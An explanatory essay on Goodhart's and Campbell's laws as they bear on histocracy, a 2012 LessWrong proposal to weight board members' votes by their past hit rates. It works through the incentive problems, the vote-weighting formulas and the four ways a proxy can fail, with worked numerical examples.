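# Goodhart's law and the scoring of decision-makers by their past votes

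## Scoring board members by their votes, and the law that warns against it

Many organisations make their important choices in committee. A foundation's board decides which applicants get money, and a bank's credit committee decides which loans to make. In any such group, some people judge better than others. An organisation could identify them by recording each member's votes to approve or reject and marking each vote right or wrong in hindsight. It could then give members with good records a bigger say. The standard objection is that a measure tends to stop working once people have something to gain by scoring well on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

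### A board that keeps score

On 17 January 2012, a writer using the name HonoreDB posted a clear version of the scheme on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, and called it histocracy. Two days earlier, in *A call for solutions and a tease of mine*, HonoreDB had invited readers to guess the idea and said it was already ten or fifteen years old.

HonoreDB (2012) argues in *Histocracy* that people can now debate a question in the open, with more information than ever, but then waste this by handing the decision to one person, a tiny committee, or a public that mostly wasn't paying attention. Organisations try to put competent people in charge, but they are bad at working out who has been right in the past. People overrate themselves, remember the right answer as having been obvious, and trust, as HonoreDB put it, "the man with the better hair". Yet any organisation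 whose members sign off on decisions together already has good data on who judges well. It knows who voted which way and, often, how things went afterwards, but it never compares the two.

The worked example is an imaginary H Foundation with a board of twelve. Each year the board reads several hundred grant applications and funds a few, and somebody records every member's vote. Some funded applicants use the money well and others fail. HonoreDB says rejected applicants will often find money elsewhere and visibly succeed or fail, though commenters doubted that this happens often. If the board later agrees on whether it should have approved an application, this "hindsight verdict" is added to the record and used to mark each member's original vote as right or wrong.

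After a while, Alice has been right 331 times and wrong 59 times, and Bob has been right 213 times and wrong 110 times. Alice's hit rate, the share of her judged votes that were right, is 85 per cent, and Bob's is 66 per cent. HonoreDB turns these records into vote weights. Alice's vote counts a little over 1.75 times as much as Bob's, so four people with her record can outvote seven with his.

The gap is much too wide to be luck. If Alice and Bob were equally able and each vote were independent of the others, a difference of 19 points over this many votes would be about six standard errors from zero. But HonoreDB mentions that they were not always present for the same votes, so Alice may have voted on easier applications.

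The scheme is appealing because it leaves people to judge applicants, which takes expertise and intuition, and has a computer score the board, which takes only counting and isn't affected by anyone's appearance. HonoreDB thought the same arithmetic would work for a company with thousands of employees. Staff would tag decisions by type and vote on the ones they felt competent to judge. Anyone who strayed outside their competence would gain little voting weight, and only the owners would judge in hindsight whether decisions had been right. Paying clients might also put their own decisions to a crowd of strangers and later report whether the advice had been good.

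All this rests on the premise that "human judgment is essentially a set of predictions". If so, one can check judgements against events and combine them mathematically. The premise is only partly true of votes. A vote for a grant contains a forecast that the project will probably work and a view about whether the possible benefit is worth the risk, and one can check only the forecast against events.

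HonoreDB did anticipate trouble. The earlier post had assumed a group with a well-defined charter, and a commenter there objected that no group has one. The answer in *Histocracy* is blunt: whoever holds power in the group settles, by their own later judgement, which decisions were correct, and no other standard is needed. The post also concedes that consequences can be hard to evaluate even in hindsight, that factional politics could spoil the verdicts, and that a clique might pile up voting weight and abuse it before anyone could take it away. The author had no data on which to test the scheme and said so: "People need to try it before we can test it." Groups should therefore begin with a non-binding trial and switch only when the scheme beats what they already do. (Groups that decide by simple majority, HonoreDB added, might as well switch at once.)

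The 2012 case for histocracy rested on plausibility, and so did the replies. The top comment welcomed the idea of measurement but warned that "you get what you measure, not what you wanted to measure". It gave the example of a cautious and a bold board member, in which the cautious one ends up with nearly all the influence. Another reply identified the problem as Goodhart's law.

The commenter had in mind a *proxy*, the technical word for a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing one wants to know. The H Foundation wants to know who has good judgement but can't observe that, so it records hit rates. As long as nobody cares about hit rates, they may correlate quite well with good judgement.

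### From crime figures to university audits

Several people noticed the weakness of proxies at around the same time, each in a different field. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote on research methods, noticed it in government statistics. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he offered "pessimistic laws" about quantitative social indicators. The more officials use an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

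Campbell's clearest example came from Chicago, which took elaborate precautions against fraud in its elections and hardly any in its census. People there still distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political purposes until recently. If he was right, the motive to tamper with figures matters more than the opportunity.

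A case closer to the H Foundation comes from employment offices. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff hurried through their interviews. When managers instead counted job placements, the staff turned to the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The staff didn't falsify any figures, but they chose what to work on with the figures in mind, and a board member who can choose when to vote could do the same.

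Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", which is a reason to read the laws with caution. In the same paper, he urged evaluation researchers to refuse what he called ad hominem research and to evaluate programmes, never individual people. He argued that findings about one administrator do not generalise to other settings, and that people whose careers depend on an evaluation have the power to sabotage it and will try. He conceded that the second reason was partly cowardice. His advice applies directly to Alice and Bob, because histocracy evaluates individual board members and bases their voting power on the results.

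*Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account by Goodhart, traces the law to monetary policy in the early 1970s. Central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not control it directly, so they began to target a monetary aggregate, a total such as cash plus bank deposits. Each country picked the aggregate that had so far shown the steadiest relation to national income and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Goodhart writes that the oil shock and the property boom and bust could explain some of the damage, but the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he named the pattern after himself and said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

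Goodhart had seen one such collapse up close. Around 1970, he worked at the Bank of England on estimates of how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relation looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, because a stable relation would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. After the Bank abolished the limits in 1971, banks competed hard for deposits by paying close to market rates, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than the relation predicted. Critics blamed loose policy for the relation's failure after a couple of years. Goodhart thought the relation described how banks and depositors behaved under the old rules, and the Bank had used it to justify changing those rules.

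The parallel with voting records is fairly exact. Suppose the H Foundation looks back over ten years of minutes and finds that members with high hit rates are its best judges. Those members were not trying to have high hit rates. Once hit rates decide who has power, members will try to raise them, and the pattern may no longer hold.

Goodhart has never claimed much for his Sydney remark. He calls it a humorous, throwaway line that rested on "just some limited empirical observation", and contrasts it with the Lucas critique, in which the American economist Robert Lucas worked out from theory why people change their behaviour when policy changes. He told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles. Some systematic support came later. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper of 1986, *On Some Recent Developments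 in Monetary Economics*, reports a comparison by Andersen (1985) across developed countries, in which the targeted aggregate in each country related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. This fits the law well but is not conclusive. Each country had picked its target for a good past fit, which was probably due in part to luck, so the fit would have weakened somewhat even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

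Goodhart also pointed out that authorities like to show they have met the targets they set, so they may ignore it when the people they supervise manipulate the figures. People who quote his law usually leave this out. In the H Foundation, the same twelve people are both the supervisors and the supervised.

The version most people now know came from the study of accountability. In a 1996 book chapter, Keith Hoskin stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and thought this inevitable when people are held accountable for numbers. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, drew on Hoskin and refined his wording to, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, or 2.1. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less it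 distinguishes one student from another.

Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relations under pressure, but Strathern's sentence has no exceptions. A newsletter post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, objects that the catchy wording "can't be right", and taken literally it isn't. A runner who tries to run a faster mile does not make the stopwatch a worse measure of speed. The problem arises only when the proxy differs from the thing one wants and people can change one without the other. One has to check case by case whether a voting record has such a gap and how wide it is.

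Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell came before Goodhart. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. The best-known texts do not settle the order, because Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974 but it appeared in print only in December 1976, and Goodhart spoke in Sydney in between. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell "arguably" has precedence. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, drops the qualifier and says that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it later, independently.

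### Two claims under one name

The priority dispute matters less than a confusion it tends to hide. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that Goodhart's law has been stretched so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous. The main ambiguity is between a claim about information, that the measure no longer gives its users the information it used to, and a claim about conduct, that the activity itself gets worse. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a note from 2026, assigns the value of the measure to Goodhart and the social pressure and corruption to Campbell. This is a useful rule of thumb but a bit too tidy, since Campbell counted his sentence as two laws, one of which is about the indicator.

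The police figures in Campbell's paper show both kinds of damage. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which distorted the statistic but had little effect on crime. They could also bargain with burglars caught in the act, who could get lighter sentences by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries. This damaged the justice system as well as the statistic. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell's source here, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

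A scored board can suffer one of the two kinds of damage without the other. If the H Foundation's members judge one another leniently and agree, year after year, that nearly all their past votes were defensible, every hit rate drifts up towards 95 per cent and the records no longer distinguish Alice from Bob. But the board may still be funding the same applicants as before, in which case the foundation has lost only a source of information.

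One commenter on *Histocracy* worried that scoring could make board members too cautious. When the board approves a project, everyone's standing will change because the project will visibly succeed or fail, but when it rejects one, standings will probably stay the same because usually nobody else funds anything similar. A member who fears losing standing more than they value gaining it will vote down unorthodox proposals that no other funder would support. The hit rates might still rank members quite accurately by how well they judge ordinary applications, while the foundation stops funding anything unusual. An auditor who checked only whether the records still predicted future hit rates would find nothing wrong.

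The two claims need separate evidence. Researchers can test whether the measure has lost its information by checking whether people with good records go on to judge well by some independent standard. To test whether the activity has suffered, they have to compare decisions made with and without the scoring.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Scoring members by their votes requires a hindsight verdict on which votes were correct, and this would cause problems even if nobody tried to improve their score. One problem is who delivers the verdict. Under the original scheme the board does, and a commenter pointed out that a member who had voted no would lose power if the board later agreed that yes had been correct. That member has a strong reason to dispute or delay the verdict, and so does everyone else who voted no, who are the majority when an application is rejected. The fix suggested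 in the thread was a randomly selected jury whose own weights do not depend on the result. That deals with the conflict of interest, but the jury would still need to know what question to answer.

Suppose a woman can drive to work by the motorway or by a back road. The motorway takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, when there has been a crash. The back road always takes 50 minutes. She can't know about crashes before she sets out, and she wants to spend as little time as possible in the car. She can compare the routes by expected value, the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. The expected time is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes for the motorway and 50 minutes for the back road, so she takes the motorway. One morning there is a crash, and the drive takes her 90 minutes.

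By the time she reaches the office, she knows that the back road would have been the better choice. But given what she could have known when she left home, she was right to take the motorway, and she should take it again tomorrow. Decision quality means how good a choice was in light of what the person could have known when making it. The outcome is what happened afterwards. Good decisions lead to better outcomes on average, but any single outcome also depends a good deal on chance. HonoreDB's board is to record whether it "should have" approved an application, which could mean in light of what it could have known at the time or what it has learned since.

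The same confusion turned up in the comment thread. HonoreDB mentioned having once bought a contract on the betting market Intrade that would pay out if Sarah Palin withdrew as a vice-presidential candidate. HonoreDB thought the price was already too high but was about to go higher. Another commenter replied that making money on the trade "doesn't prove that it was a sane decision", as somebody else had probably done the same thing just before the price crashed. HonoreDB defended the trade by citing what a trader could know at the time, rather than the profit. Palin had just made a major gaffe, and the market had not yet reacted.

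Luck evens out over a long record, but the record shows who chooses better only if the better choice is also the one that usually turns out well. This is true for the commuter. Over a year of mornings she will look right nine times in ten, and anyone comparing her record with that of a colleague who insists on the back road will see who chooses better. But a foundation may face applications that will probably fail and are still worth funding, because the rare success would pay for all the failures. In that case, a longer record only makes it more certain that the member who votes yes will look like a poor judge.

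## What a right-or-wrong score rewards

Whether a member who backs long shots is a poor judge depends on how much a success would be worth compared with the cost of the grant. Suppose a grant costs the foundation C. With probability p the project succeeds and does good worth V, and otherwise it does no good. Suppose also that the board later counts a yes vote as right if the project succeeded and a no vote as right if it failed. A board could use a subtler standard, but success and failure are the easiest things to see afterwards.

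The expected value of approving the grant is pV − C, which is positive when p is greater than C/V. A member's approval threshold is the lowest probability of success at which they vote yes, and the foundation wants every member's threshold to be C/V.

Now the foundation introduces a right-or-wrong score, which counts correct and incorrect votes but ignores the stakes. A yes vote will turn out right with probability p and a no vote with probability 1 − p. A member who cares only about the score therefore votes yes when p is above one half, regardless of what the project costs or might achieve. Several of the objections in the 2012 discussion of HonoreDB's scheme rest on this comparison, though nobody there wrote it out.

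The two thresholds are the same only if V is exactly twice C. If success would be worth more than that, members with an eye on their scores will be too cautious, and will turn down everything with a probability of success between C/V and one half. If it would be worth less, they will be too bold. People in the thread worried only about caution, which makes sense for a foundation, but a bank's credit committee has the opposite problem. If a bank lends 100 and gets back 110 when the borrower repays and nothing when the borrower defaults, it needs a probability of repayment above 91 per cent to come out ahead. A committee member who wants a good score would approve borrowers with a 60 per cent chance of repaying. On a hundred such loans, that member would be right 60 times and the bank would lose 3,400.

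### Charlie, David and the two projects

The top comment in the thread named the cautious board member Charlie and the bold one David. Charlie approves only projects with a 95 per cent chance of meeting expectations. David approves the projects with the highest expected value, which are often speculative and succeed about one time in ten. The commenter estimated that Charlie would end up with about nine times as many votes as David.

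Another commenter gave the example of two projects that each cost 100 units of money. The safe one has a 90 per cent chance of producing 150, so its expected value after costs is 0.9 × 150 − 100 = 35. The speculative one has a 10 per cent chance of producing 2,000, so its expected value after costs is 0.1 × 2,000 − 100 = 100. The speculative project has nearly three times the expected value, but a member who votes for it will probably be scored as wrong.

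With a hundred projects of each kind, funding all the safe ones yields 3,500 on average and gives whoever voted for them 90 right votes, while funding all the speculative ones yields 10,000 and gives their supporters 10. Luck has little effect on the comparison at this scale. The foundation loses money on the speculative projects only if fewer than five succeed, which has a probability of about 2 per cent if the projects succeed or fail independently.

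One reply in the thread was that a risk-averse organisation doesn't want people like David to gain influence. This is a fair concern when a foundation makes few grants. If it funds only ten projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them fail, and its trustees may reasonably refuse that gamble. But a right-or-wrong score is a poor way to express their caution, because it favours a yes vote only when a project has a better than 50 per cent chance of success, however large the potential return. A project that costs 100 and has a 45 per cent chance of producing 2,000 has an expected value of 800 after costs. If the foundation funded ten like it, the chance that all would fail is about a quarter of one per cent. Almost no trustee would refuse that risk, but a member protecting a score would vote no.

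According to the same reply, organisations that don't mind risk should take account of opportunity costs in their verdicts, and record a rejection as a mistake if the project still looks in hindsight to have had a high expected value. A yes vote for a speculative project could then count as right even if the project failed, and David would no longer look incompetent merely for taking good bets. But the board would have to estimate in hindsight what a project's odds had been, which is much harder than seeing whether it worked.

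A further commenter objected that this "misses the heart of that criticism", because mistakes have different magnitudes. The objection holds even if the board's verdicts are perfect. Suppose that, alongside the safe projects, one application has a 10 per cent chance of producing 20,000. Rejecting it forgoes an expected 1,900, slightly more than the 1,890 forgone by rejecting 54 safe projects. A member who approves all 54 safe projects and rejects the big one has a hit rate of 98 per cent, while a member who does the reverse has a hit rate of under 2 per cent but has done the foundation slightly more good. To reflect this, the score would have to add up the sizes of the mistakes instead of just counting votes as right or wrong.

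### From hit rates to vote weights

How much influence David loses depends on the formula that turns hit rates into vote weights. HonoreDB gave Alice a little over 1.75 times Bob's weight, which matches a weight of −log(1 − c) for a member with hit rate c. Alice was wrong in 59 of 390 votes and Bob in 110 of 323, which makes the ratio 1.753. The formula also fits the thread's discussion of the mathematics, in which each side's chances of being mistaken are multiplied together, member by member, and the side with the smaller product wins. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum of weights.

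HonoreDB also mentioned Laplace's correction, which adds one right and one wrong vote to everybody's record so that a short run of luck doesn't count as certainty. With the correction the ratio is 1.747. (The claim that four Alices can outvote seven Bobs is so finely balanced that it holds for the raw records and fails for the corrected ones.)

HonoreDB's formula uses each member's chance of being wrong, 0.15 for Alice and 0.34 for Bob, but leaves out their chances of being right. HonoreDB told a doubtful commenter that the mathematics really is that simple if members vote independently, but even then the formula needs both chances. Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be right beforehand, and Alice votes yes while Bob votes no. If yes is right, the probability of these votes is about 0.85 × 0.34 = 0.29. If no is right, it is about 0.15 × 0.66 = 0.10. The odds in favour of yes are therefore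 about 2.9 to 1. Each member contributes the odds c/(1 − c), where c is the member's chance of being right, so the correct weight is the log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)). Alice's weight is then 2.6 times Bob's.

Another participant in the discussion complained that the scheme needed a theorem establishing which algorithm was best. Economists had proved such a theorem thirty years earlier. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members have the same objectives but differ in their ability to identify the right course of action. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit them and an earlier paper by Shapley with the result that log-odds weights give the group its best chance of choosing correctly when votes are independent and the two options are equally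 likely to be right.

Shapley and Grofman illustrate it with five people, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. If one of the best two decides alone, the group is right 90 per cent of the time. Simple majority voting does worse, at 87.7 per cent. Proper weights raise the figure to 92.7 per cent, because in effect they let the two best members decide when they agree and let the other three break the tie when they don't. HonoreDB's formula would do exactly as well here because, as Shapley and Grofman point out, many different sets of weights produce the same winning coalitions, and only the coalitions affect the group's decision.

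HonoreDB's formula gives weaker judges too much weight. In a second example of theirs, three people are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, and the group is most accurate when the third decides everything. HonoreDB's formula gives the other two enough combined weight to overrule the third, which lowers the group's accuracy from 70 to 67 per cent. Someone who votes by tossing a coin should have no weight, and has none under log-odds weighting, but HonoreDB's formula gives them over a third of Alice's weight, so three people tossing coins could outvote her.

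The better formula penalises David more. HonoreDB's weights favour Charlie over David by 28 to 1, compared with nine to one in the original comment. Log-odds weights make David's weight negative, so a yes from him counts as a no with about three-quarters of the weight of a no from Charlie. The table shows this calculation for three members who each vote on the hundred safe and hundred speculative projects, assuming the board manages to judge every vote.

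| How the member votes | Right votes out of 200 | Expected gain if the board followed the member | HonoreDB's weight | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to safe, no to speculative | 180 | 3,500 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Yes to everything | 100 | 13,500 | 0.69 | 0 |
| No to safe, yes to speculative | 20 | 10,000 | 0.11 | −2.20 |

The member who would have earned the foundation the most has no say under the mathematically superior rule. This isn't a flaw in the theorem, because David's approval is a sign that a project will probably fail, and anyone trying to predict success should use it that way. The theorem maximises the number of correct verdicts, so a group that applies it to the wrong kind of verdict will get more of those verdicts right without necessarily getting more of what it wants.

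A real David would have a better record, since he would also reject hopeless applications. If half of all applications were hopeless and both men got credit for rejecting them, David's hit rate would rise to 55 per cent and Charlie's to 97.5. Charlie would still have between 4.6 and 18 times David's weight, depending on the formula. The original comment also described how the problem could get worse. If David votes against Charlie's projects because they are dull and the money could do more elsewhere, and Charlie's growing influence leads the board to fund only those projects, David will be on record as opposing a series of successes.

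Shapley and Grofman suggest a partial solution. They write that a group with reason to be wary of one option should require a special majority for that option and leave the individual weights alone. A foundation could do the reverse and lower the threshold for projects with large payoffs. The speculative project above is worth funding at any probability over 5 per cent, so David's approval, which signals a probability of 10 per cent, would be enough to pass it if nobody else had a view. But someone would have to estimate the payoff of each application first, and that is a large part of the board's job. A lower threshold also wouldn't change members' incentives, because their weights would still depend on how often they were right.

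The theorem also requires the votes to be independent, and HonoreDB conceded that the scheme "will double-count terribly in large groups". If Bob copied all of Alice's votes, he would acquire her record and her weight, and the board would count her opinion twice. One commenter observed that two people who always agree should together have the weight of one. For groups with factions, Shapley and Grofman similarly suggest finding the best rule within each bloc and then weighting each bloc as a single voter.

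Both formulas also reduce a person's ability to one number. A commenter under *A call for solutions and a tease of mine* noticed that someone who is good at predicting failures may be bad at predicting successes, and a single hit rate doesn't show the difference.

### Protecting an average

So far we have assumed that every vote is eventually judged right or wrong. In practice, rejections rarely are, which gives members a reason to be stricter than the one-half threshold. The size of this effect depends on how good a record they have to protect. No commenter worked it out, but the calculation is short.

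Suppose Alice has a hit rate of h and holds the deciding vote on an application. If she approves it, the board will certainly judge her vote. A vote that proves right lifts her average in proportion to 1 − h, and one that proves wrong lowers it in proportion to h. On balance, approving changes her average in proportion to p(1 − h) − (1 − p)h, which simplifies to p − h. If she rejects the application, the board will judge her vote only with probability q. By the same reasoning, rejecting changes her average in proportion to q(1 − p − h). She does better to approve when the first quantity exceeds the second:

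p > (h(1 − q) + q) / (1 + q)

Alice's hit rate is 85%, and one in ten of her rejections is later judged right or wrong, so her approval threshold is a 79% chance of success. She will vote down a project with a 75% chance, however much it might achieve.

| Member's hit rate | The board never judges rejections | It judges one in ten | It judges half | It judges all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 per cent (Bob) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
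| 85 per cent (Alice) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 95 per cent (Charlie) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Bob, who has little to lose, is the most willing to take a chance, and Charlie is the least. The effect also grows with influence. If a member's vote cannot change whether the board funds the project, voting yes does not make them more likely to be judged, so their best threshold returns to one half. Only a member likely to swing the decision has reason to vote no to avoid being judged. Under weighted voting, the members most likely to swing decisions are those with the best records.

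This assumes that Alice has to vote. If she can abstain without penalty, she can do better. A yes raises her average only if p is above h, and a no raises it only if 1 − p is above h, so she does best to abstain when p is between 1 − h and h. With a hit rate of 0.85, she skips every application whose chance of success is between 15 and 85 per cent. If applications were spread evenly over all probabilities, that would be 70 per cent of them. The votes she does cast tend to raise her average, which widens the range she skips.

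A commenter had imagined Charlie abstaining whenever the chance of success is between 5 and 95 per cent, voting yes above that range and no below it. Charlie builds a good reputation by "only telling you what you already knew". David is wrong far more often but tells the organisation things it didn't know. Charlie's abstention range is exactly what the arithmetic gives for a hit rate of 95 per cent.

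A few easy votes are enough to earn a high score. Even with Laplace's correction, a newcomer who votes on five obvious applications and gets them all right has a hit rate of 6/7, or 86 per cent, which is higher than Alice's after 390 votes. HonoreDB's plan to tag decisions by type would stop people from earning weight in one field and using it in another, but they could still earn it from the easy cases in each field.

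Members can also gain weight from votes they don't care about and use it on ones they do. A critic in the thread predicted that people would weigh in on "slam-dunks" and on decisions in which they had a personal stake, leaving difficult questions to people with ulterior motives. Suppose a member who has been right in 85 votes out of 100 then votes on 100 near-certainties and is right on 99. The member's hit rate rises to 92 per cent, and their weight under HonoreDB's formula rises by a third. The member could then cast ten votes to benefit friends and, even if the board judged all ten wrong, still have more weight than at the start.

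Two people can do this together. A commenter remarked that collusion would be rewarded because the weights are convex, meaning that each extra point on a hit rate adds more weight than the one before, at least for anyone who is right more than half the time. Two friends with hit rates of 75 per cent have a combined weight of 2.77 under HonoreDB's formula. If one takes the easy votes and reaches 95 per cent while the other takes the hard ones and drops to 55, their average stays the same but their combined weight rises to 3.79. The proportional increase is slightly larger with log-odds weights.

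Participants suggested making votes count for less as they age, perhaps through a running rating like the one chess players have. They also suggested capping the weights so that no vote counts for more than ten times any other, which would cut Charlie's advantage over David from 28-fold to 10-fold. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) also limits the weights, and estimates each voter's reliability separately for each issue. Such limits reduce what a member can gain from an inflated record, though Charlie would still have more weight than David. Some commenters wanted members to state probabilities instead of voting yes or no, which would at least let David say that he expects his projects to fail.

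MacDonald counts abstention as an advantage in *Ikanocracy*, an undated proposal for governing a whole country on much the same principle as histocracy. Each citizen starts with one voting share. Some years after a decision, citizens vote on whether it was correct. Those who were on the wrong side lose up to a quarter of their shares, depending on how one-sided the later vote is. Those who were on the right side gain shares, and gain more if few people were right. Abstainers keep what they had. MacDonald expects citizens with no strong opinion to abstain because they won't want to risk their shares on an even chance, and thinks this will leave a clearer signal from those who know something.

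MacDonald's formula does not give them that incentive. In the worked example, 70 per cent of those voting support an invasion and 30 per cent oppose it, and the invasion is later judged a mistake. Supporters lose about 17 per cent of their shares and opponents gain 53 per cent. For a citizen who expects roughly that split and thinks the two sides equally likely to be right, voting no is a very good bet, with an even chance of gaining 53 per cent or losing 17. More generally, if the stakes are the same whichever side proves right, citizens who want their shares to grow as fast as possible over many votes should vote yes whenever they think the probability that yes is right is higher than the proportion of voters supporting it. The formula does discourage people from voting with a majority for safety, and from copying someone like Alice once everyone else does. It also encourages undecided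 citizens to return to voting, on whichever side is less popular.

### Kind verdicts and convenient failures

Members can also improve their records after the vote by judging their own past decisions kindly. Under HonoreDB's formula, Alice's weight will be about 1 per cent higher if the board finds her latest vote right than if it finds it wrong. For a new member with seven right votes and three wrong ones, the difference is 28 per cent, so newcomers have the most reason to argue over a verdict. Since HonoreDB's board records a verdict only when it reaches a consensus, a newcomer could keep an embarrassing case off the record by refusing to agree.

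MacDonald's citizens have the same conflict of interest, because they can vote to defend their own earlier votes. MacDonald relies on people who abstained the first time, and on those who have joined since, to overrule them. In the invasion example, supporters held 40 per cent of the shares, opponents 20 per cent and abstainers the remaining 40. If everyone who took part stood by their original vote and nobody new joined, the review would condemn the invasion only if people holding more than half of the abstainers' shares voted to condemn it, and more would be needed if any other abstainers voted to defend it. MacDonald's second safeguard is to repeat the review every ten years until the result is stable. Anyone who defends a bad decision may then lose shares once for the decision and again for the defence. This could work in a country with a steady supply of new voters, but it is less likely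 to work on a board of twelve, where most of the people at the second review will have taken part in the first.

A voter can also help bring about the outcome that makes their vote look right. A commenter on *A call for solutions and a tease of mine* described a group choosing between two techniques. One member predicts that the first won't work, but the group chooses it anyway, so that member now gains if it fails. The commenter called this a "very catastrophic" side-effect, because a group depends on its dissenters still doing their best to make its decisions succeed. The member could make failure more likely just by answering questions slowly or leaving a fault for someone else to find.

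The reply cited the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that prediction markets, in which people bet on events, have resisted manipulation very well. But it acknowledged that most bettors in those markets had no personal stake in whether a technique succeeded, whereas a member of the group would. In the later thread, a commenter made a similar distinction. A charity's board usually has little to do with a project after approving the money, so its members have few chances to spoil it. Engineers who vote on the design of their own product then spend months building it, even if they voted for a different design.

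## Four ways a proxy fails, applied to voting records

A member's record can mislead because the member picked easy applications or because the member was lucky. Hiding the scoring formula might discourage members from picking easy applications but would not remove the effect of luck, so a board needs to know which problem it has. The usual classification comes from Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, who proposed that proxies fail through at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each one a simple mathematical model. In these models, a regulator cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever has an M above some threshold. Here the regulator is the H Foundation, G is a member's judgement and M is the member's hit rate.

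### The luckiest record

In the regressional model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting people with high scores means selecting partly for the goal and partly for noise, so the top scorers are on average less good than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact metric.

Suppose each of the foundation's twelve members has the same 70 per cent chance of being right on any vote, and each has cast 50 votes that the board has since judged. Luck alone gives their hit rates a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the twelve records will be between 80 and 81 per cent and the worst about 59. Under HonoreDB's formula, the luckiest member has about 1.8 times the weight of the unluckiest, which is slightly more than Alice's advantage over Bob.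 With log-odds weights, the ratio is nearly four.

Over the next 50 votes, the luckiest member will probably be right about 70 per cent of the time, like everyone else. Someone who saw the member's hit rate fall by ten points might conclude that influence had made the member careless, when only the member's luck had changed.

Decision analysts know this effect as the optimizer's curse, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an error whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who takes it at face value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then comes top more often on merit. (Smith and Winkler (2007)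 had to correct their figures for this, but the pattern survived.)

Their remedy, which they describe as disciplined scepticism, is to shrink each estimate towards the average. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a member's true hit rate is

average + (record − average) × (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

In the example, ability doesn't vary, so the fraction is zero and everyone's estimate is 70 per cent, which is correct. If true hit rates varied around 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the fraction after 50 votes would be 25/(25 + 42), or 0.37, and someone with a record of 80 per cent would get an estimate of 74 per cent. This is roughly the same as adding 83 imaginary votes to everyone's record, 70 per cent of them right. Laplace's correction, which HonoreDB mentioned, adds two imaginary votes.

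*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes regressional error as the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". This works for estimating each member's accuracy but not for ranking members, because the adjustment moves the scores of members with equally long records towards the average by the same fraction, which leaves their order unchanged. If one member is truly right 75 per cent of the time and another 70, the weaker one will have the better record after 50 votes about a quarter of the time, and no adjustment to the two scores can show when this has happened. After 390 votes each, as many as Alice has cast, the chance is about 5 per cent.

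Shrinking does change the order when some records are longer than others. On the same assumptions, a newcomer with nine right votes out of ten drops from 90 per cent to 72, while Alice's 85 per cent drops only to 82. The foundation should still prefer whoever has the highest adjusted score, because it has no better way to choose with the information it has. To rank its members correctly more often, it needs more votes or another source of information about them.

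### Good records outside their range

In the extremal mechanism, selecting for extreme values of the metric leads to cases where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, people have learned a simplified relation from ordinary cases, and the terms they left out matter in extreme ones. In the second, the relation itself changes at some point a, so that the goal G equals the metric M plus x below a, and M plus y above it. Their example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

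This happens when a board uses a record earned on ordinary proposals to decide an extraordinary one. Suppose most of the H Foundation's applicants are established charities that want small grants, and Alice is very good at reading their accounts and questioning their referees. Then a new team asks for half the year's budget to try something nobody has done before. The team has no accounts, and its referees can only guess how the project will go. Alice's vote still counts 1.75 times as much as Bob's, though little in her record is relevant to this kind of decision. HonoreDB's plan to tag decisions by type would help only once the board had judged enough decisions of that type, and extraordinary proposals are rare.

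The board might not notice the problem for years. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a proxy can show no sign of breaking down while people optimise it only weakly. If the board uses records just to break ties, a misplaced weight will seldom change a decision. If it lets the members with the best records decide, the same misplaced weight could cost it half a year's budget.

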